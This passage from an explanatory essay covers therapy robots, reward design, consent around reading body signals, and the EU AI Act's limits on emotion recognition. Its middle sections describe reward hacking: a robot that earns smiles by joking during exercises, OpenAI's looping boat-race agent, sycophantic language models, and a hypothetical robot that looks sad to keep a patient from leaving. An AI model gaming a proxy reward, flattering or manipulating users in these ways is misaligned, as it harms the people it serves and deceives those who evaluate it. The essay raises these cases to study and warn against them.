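All 16 children who took the final test improved. Their scores rose by about seven points in both numerical operations and mathematical reasoning, on a test where the national average is about 100. But Clabaugh and colleagues had no control group, and the children were also attending full-time educational and therapeutic programmes. Taking a similar test twice within six weeks may also have helped. Children improved whether or not the robot managed to adapt to them, so the gains can't be credited to the adaptation.

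Seven of the children had recordings good enough for observers to judge engagement. Observers counted a child as engaged if the child paid full attention, responded promptly to the robot or asked others for guidance. These children were engaged 65% of the time, with no trend over the month. Children whose best level was low were less engaged, possibly because they had to sit through many games that were too hard before the robot found that level. Signs of distress could have helped the robot adjust sooner. For example, if a child pushed the tablet away during the second hard game, it could have dropped a level without waiting for dozens more results.

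A simpler rule may work as well. Clabaugh and colleagues describe another month-long study with autistic children, by Scassellati and colleagues, in which the robot raised or lowered the difficulty when a child's performance crossed fixed thresholds. The robot didn't need ten sessions of experimenting, and the children's attention skills with adults improved even when it was not there.

Performance is also a poor guide to when the robot should speak. *Policy Learning for Social Robot-Led Physiotherapy* (2025) notes that an exercise robot by Winkle and colleagues learned better behaviour from real sessions but struggled with timing. The man's posture or gaze might show that he is in the middle of a difficult reach and would rather not hear a joke, whereas a count of repetitions arrives too late to show this.

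### Earning smiles without helping

Roboticists call the difficulty of choosing the right reward the "curse of goal specification", as Akalin and Loutfi mention. The made-up numbers below show why a proxy can work well at first and then fail:

| Robot's behaviour | Smiles in ten minutes | Exercises in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 1 | 30 |
| Encourages the man between exercises | 4 | 40 |
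| Tells jokes between exercises | 7 | 38 |
| Tells jokes during exercises | 12 | 20 |

Rewarding smiles leads the robot to the better choice when it can only stay silent or encourage him, but to the worst choice when it has all four options. Smiles are as easy to detect as before, but the robot can now produce them in a way that interferes with the exercise. Praising every sloppy repetition could have the same effect, as could conversation that distracts him from the shelf. Researchers who judged this robot by the smiles it produced, as Tega's did when they used the same software for the reward and the outcome, would record a success even though the robot had chosen the worst option.

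Experiments with robots have shown parts of this problem. Goetz and Kiesler found that people enjoyed a playful robot more but cooperated better with a serious one, according to Tapus and colleagues. Robovie sped up its gestures because a visitor stared at them. In the Kiwi study, children were engaged about 70% of the time if the robot had spoken in the past minute, and less than half the time if it hadn't. Kiwi did not learn from engagement, but a robot that did might learn to talk constantly.

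None of the robots in these experiments learned over weeks to charm its user at the expense of therapy. They had little opportunity, since most chose from a handful of prepared remarks or movements during short sessions. The expectation that a more capable robot would do so is based on how other learning systems have behaved. In 2016, OpenAI described a program that was meant to win a boat race in a video game but learned to circle a lagoon instead, repeatedly hitting the same targets for points. Language models trained on people's ratings have tended to agree with users' mistaken opinions, partly because people like being agreed with.

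A robot that uses a language model to talk can say almost anything, so it has far more ways to please its user than iCat had with its four kinds of support. If it also learns from its user's facial expressions, it will very likely learn to flatter. Researchers could test this prediction by checking over several months whether smiles and therapy results continue to rise together.

Human therapists also joke and praise generously, and few patients would call that manipulation. One difference between such encouragement and manipulation is whether the patient would object if he knew the reason for it. Most people would accept the explanation "I told you a joke because you looked fed up and had six repetitions left," but not "I looked sad when you got up because that makes you stay," even if nobody programmed the robot to do that.

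### Consent and the heartbeat

When a robot asks the man whether it is standing too close, he can shrug or change the subject, but he can't easily withhold his heartbeat and may not know what it reveals. A sensor he wears so the robot can keep a pleasant distance might also detect pain he doesn't want to discuss, or how upset he was after his daughter's visit.

*Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots* (Wilson, 2022) defines autonomy as the ability to act independently and make one's own decisions without coercion or outside pressure. It involves independence, choice, control and identity, which includes a person's goals and values. A robot that reads the body without asking mainly threatens choice and control, because its users don't decide what to disclose and can't correct conclusions they don't know about. This matters particularly for the people such robots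 are meant to help, since age, illness or disability often already limits their autonomy.

Wilson gives an example from the design of a robot to guide blind people. The design team, which included people with visual impairments, rejected the idea that the robot should approach anyone who seemed to need guidance. They wanted to decide for themselves if and when to get help, even though the robot might well have been right about who needed it.

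Consent at the start of treatment solves only part of the problem. One signature covers thousands of later readings, and a patient who depends on a clinic may not feel free to refuse. Patients can take off a wristband, but they may lose the robot's help if they do. Young children can't give legal consent, so in the Kiwi study guardians consented for them, and families could turn the robot off at any time. The study's recordings also captured relatives and the insides of homes, and the university does not allow the researchers to share the recordings.

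The argument for reading body signals is that ignoring them also has disadvantages. Wilson points out that people may be too shy to ask for help or unsure whether they are allowed to. Without these signals, someone else often has to guess what a man with severe aphasia or a child who does not speak wants. If the man's muscles tense whenever the robot approaches and relax whenever it retreats, a robot that takes this into account gives him an influence he would not otherwise have.

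This is a good reason to use the signals, but saying that they give him a voice exaggerates what they do. People choose what to say, and they can insist, lie or change their minds. A body reading is an interpretation of signals the person did not choose to send. It may be mistaken, and the users who would gain most from it are also the least able to contradict it.

It therefore makes sense for the robot to respond with something the user can refuse. It might back away a little, or offer a break and accept a turned head as a no. Wilson's system, Assist, relies on speech and gaze. It distinguishes five levels of need, from a user who is absorbed in the task to one who is looking to the robot for information, and gives only as much help as the level calls for. Unlike sweating, looking at the robot is something a user can do on purpose to call it over. Wilson acknowledges that researchers still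 need a way to measure whether such a design supports autonomy.

Respecting the user's wishes is harder when those wishes conflict. Tapus and Mataric intended their robot always to defer to the patient, but the man at the shelf may want both to stop now and to regain the use of his arm. He could settle this himself in advance by telling the robot to urge him through ten repetitions even if he grumbles, but to stop at once if he says a certain word.

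### What European law allows

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in "workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons (quoted by the law firm Wiggin). According to Recital 44, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the Act bans these systems because they are intrusive and power in such places is unequal (reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX). A pupil's or parent's consent therefore does not lift the ban.

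Under the Act, an emotion recognition system infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. The definition in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3* covers data about physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, so it can include heart rate and skin conductance as well as faces. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* does not count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions. It also excludes detecting an obvious expression, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. For example, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, detecting a smile is allowed, but concluding that the person is happy is emotion recognition.

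The same electrodes can thus fall inside or outside the definition, depending on what the program infers from them. A robot that uses smiles as its reward signal is a borderline case. Its designers could argue that it only counts lip movements, but they presumably chose smiles because they wanted users to be happy.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed some of the Act's other rules and left this ban in place. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* confirms that the transparency duties kept their original date. The main dates are now:

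| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is analysing them | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems, including permitted emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in certain regulated products, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A tutor like Tega, which estimated valence from preschoolers' faces, would now fall under the ban if a European school used it for ordinary lessons. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so some experiments may still be possible. A tutor that adapts only to mistakes, as Kiwi did, could avoid the ban because it does not infer emotions, but it might still count as high-risk if the school used its assessments to steer pupils' learning.

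A robot that coaches stroke patients in a clinic is in a different position, because the patient is neither at work nor at school. But the therapist is at work. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* stresses the need for safeguards that prevent a system from detecting workers' emotions, so the robot should not analyse the therapist's face along with the patient's.

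A therapy robot for autistic children in a school depends on the medical exception. Recital 44 mentions systems for therapeutic use, which supports the case for a robot that its maker sells strictly for therapy. A general tutoring robot relabelled as a "wellbeing" tutor would have a much weaker case, since eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* describes the exceptions as narrow.

Therapy robots already in use may not have to meet the high-risk duties for years. For a system that was on the market before the starting date, the duties apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

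The Act also bans some forms of manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age or disability, in any setting. These bans apply only when a system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, but they cover the system's effects as well as its maker's aims. If a robot learned to look sad whenever a lonely patient tried to leave, and this significantly harmed the patient, the robot could therefore fall under a ban even if its maker never intended the behaviour.

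*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* requires whoever deploys a permitted system to inform the people it analyses. Being informed does not give them the right to refuse, but data protection law may. That law can make a system unlawful even if the AI Act permits it, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. A patient's heart rate is health data, and a clinic needs a specific legal ground to process it, such as explicit consent. If the clinic relies on consent, the man at the shelf must be free to refuse, and he is much freer if the clinic can also offer him a coach that only counts magazines.
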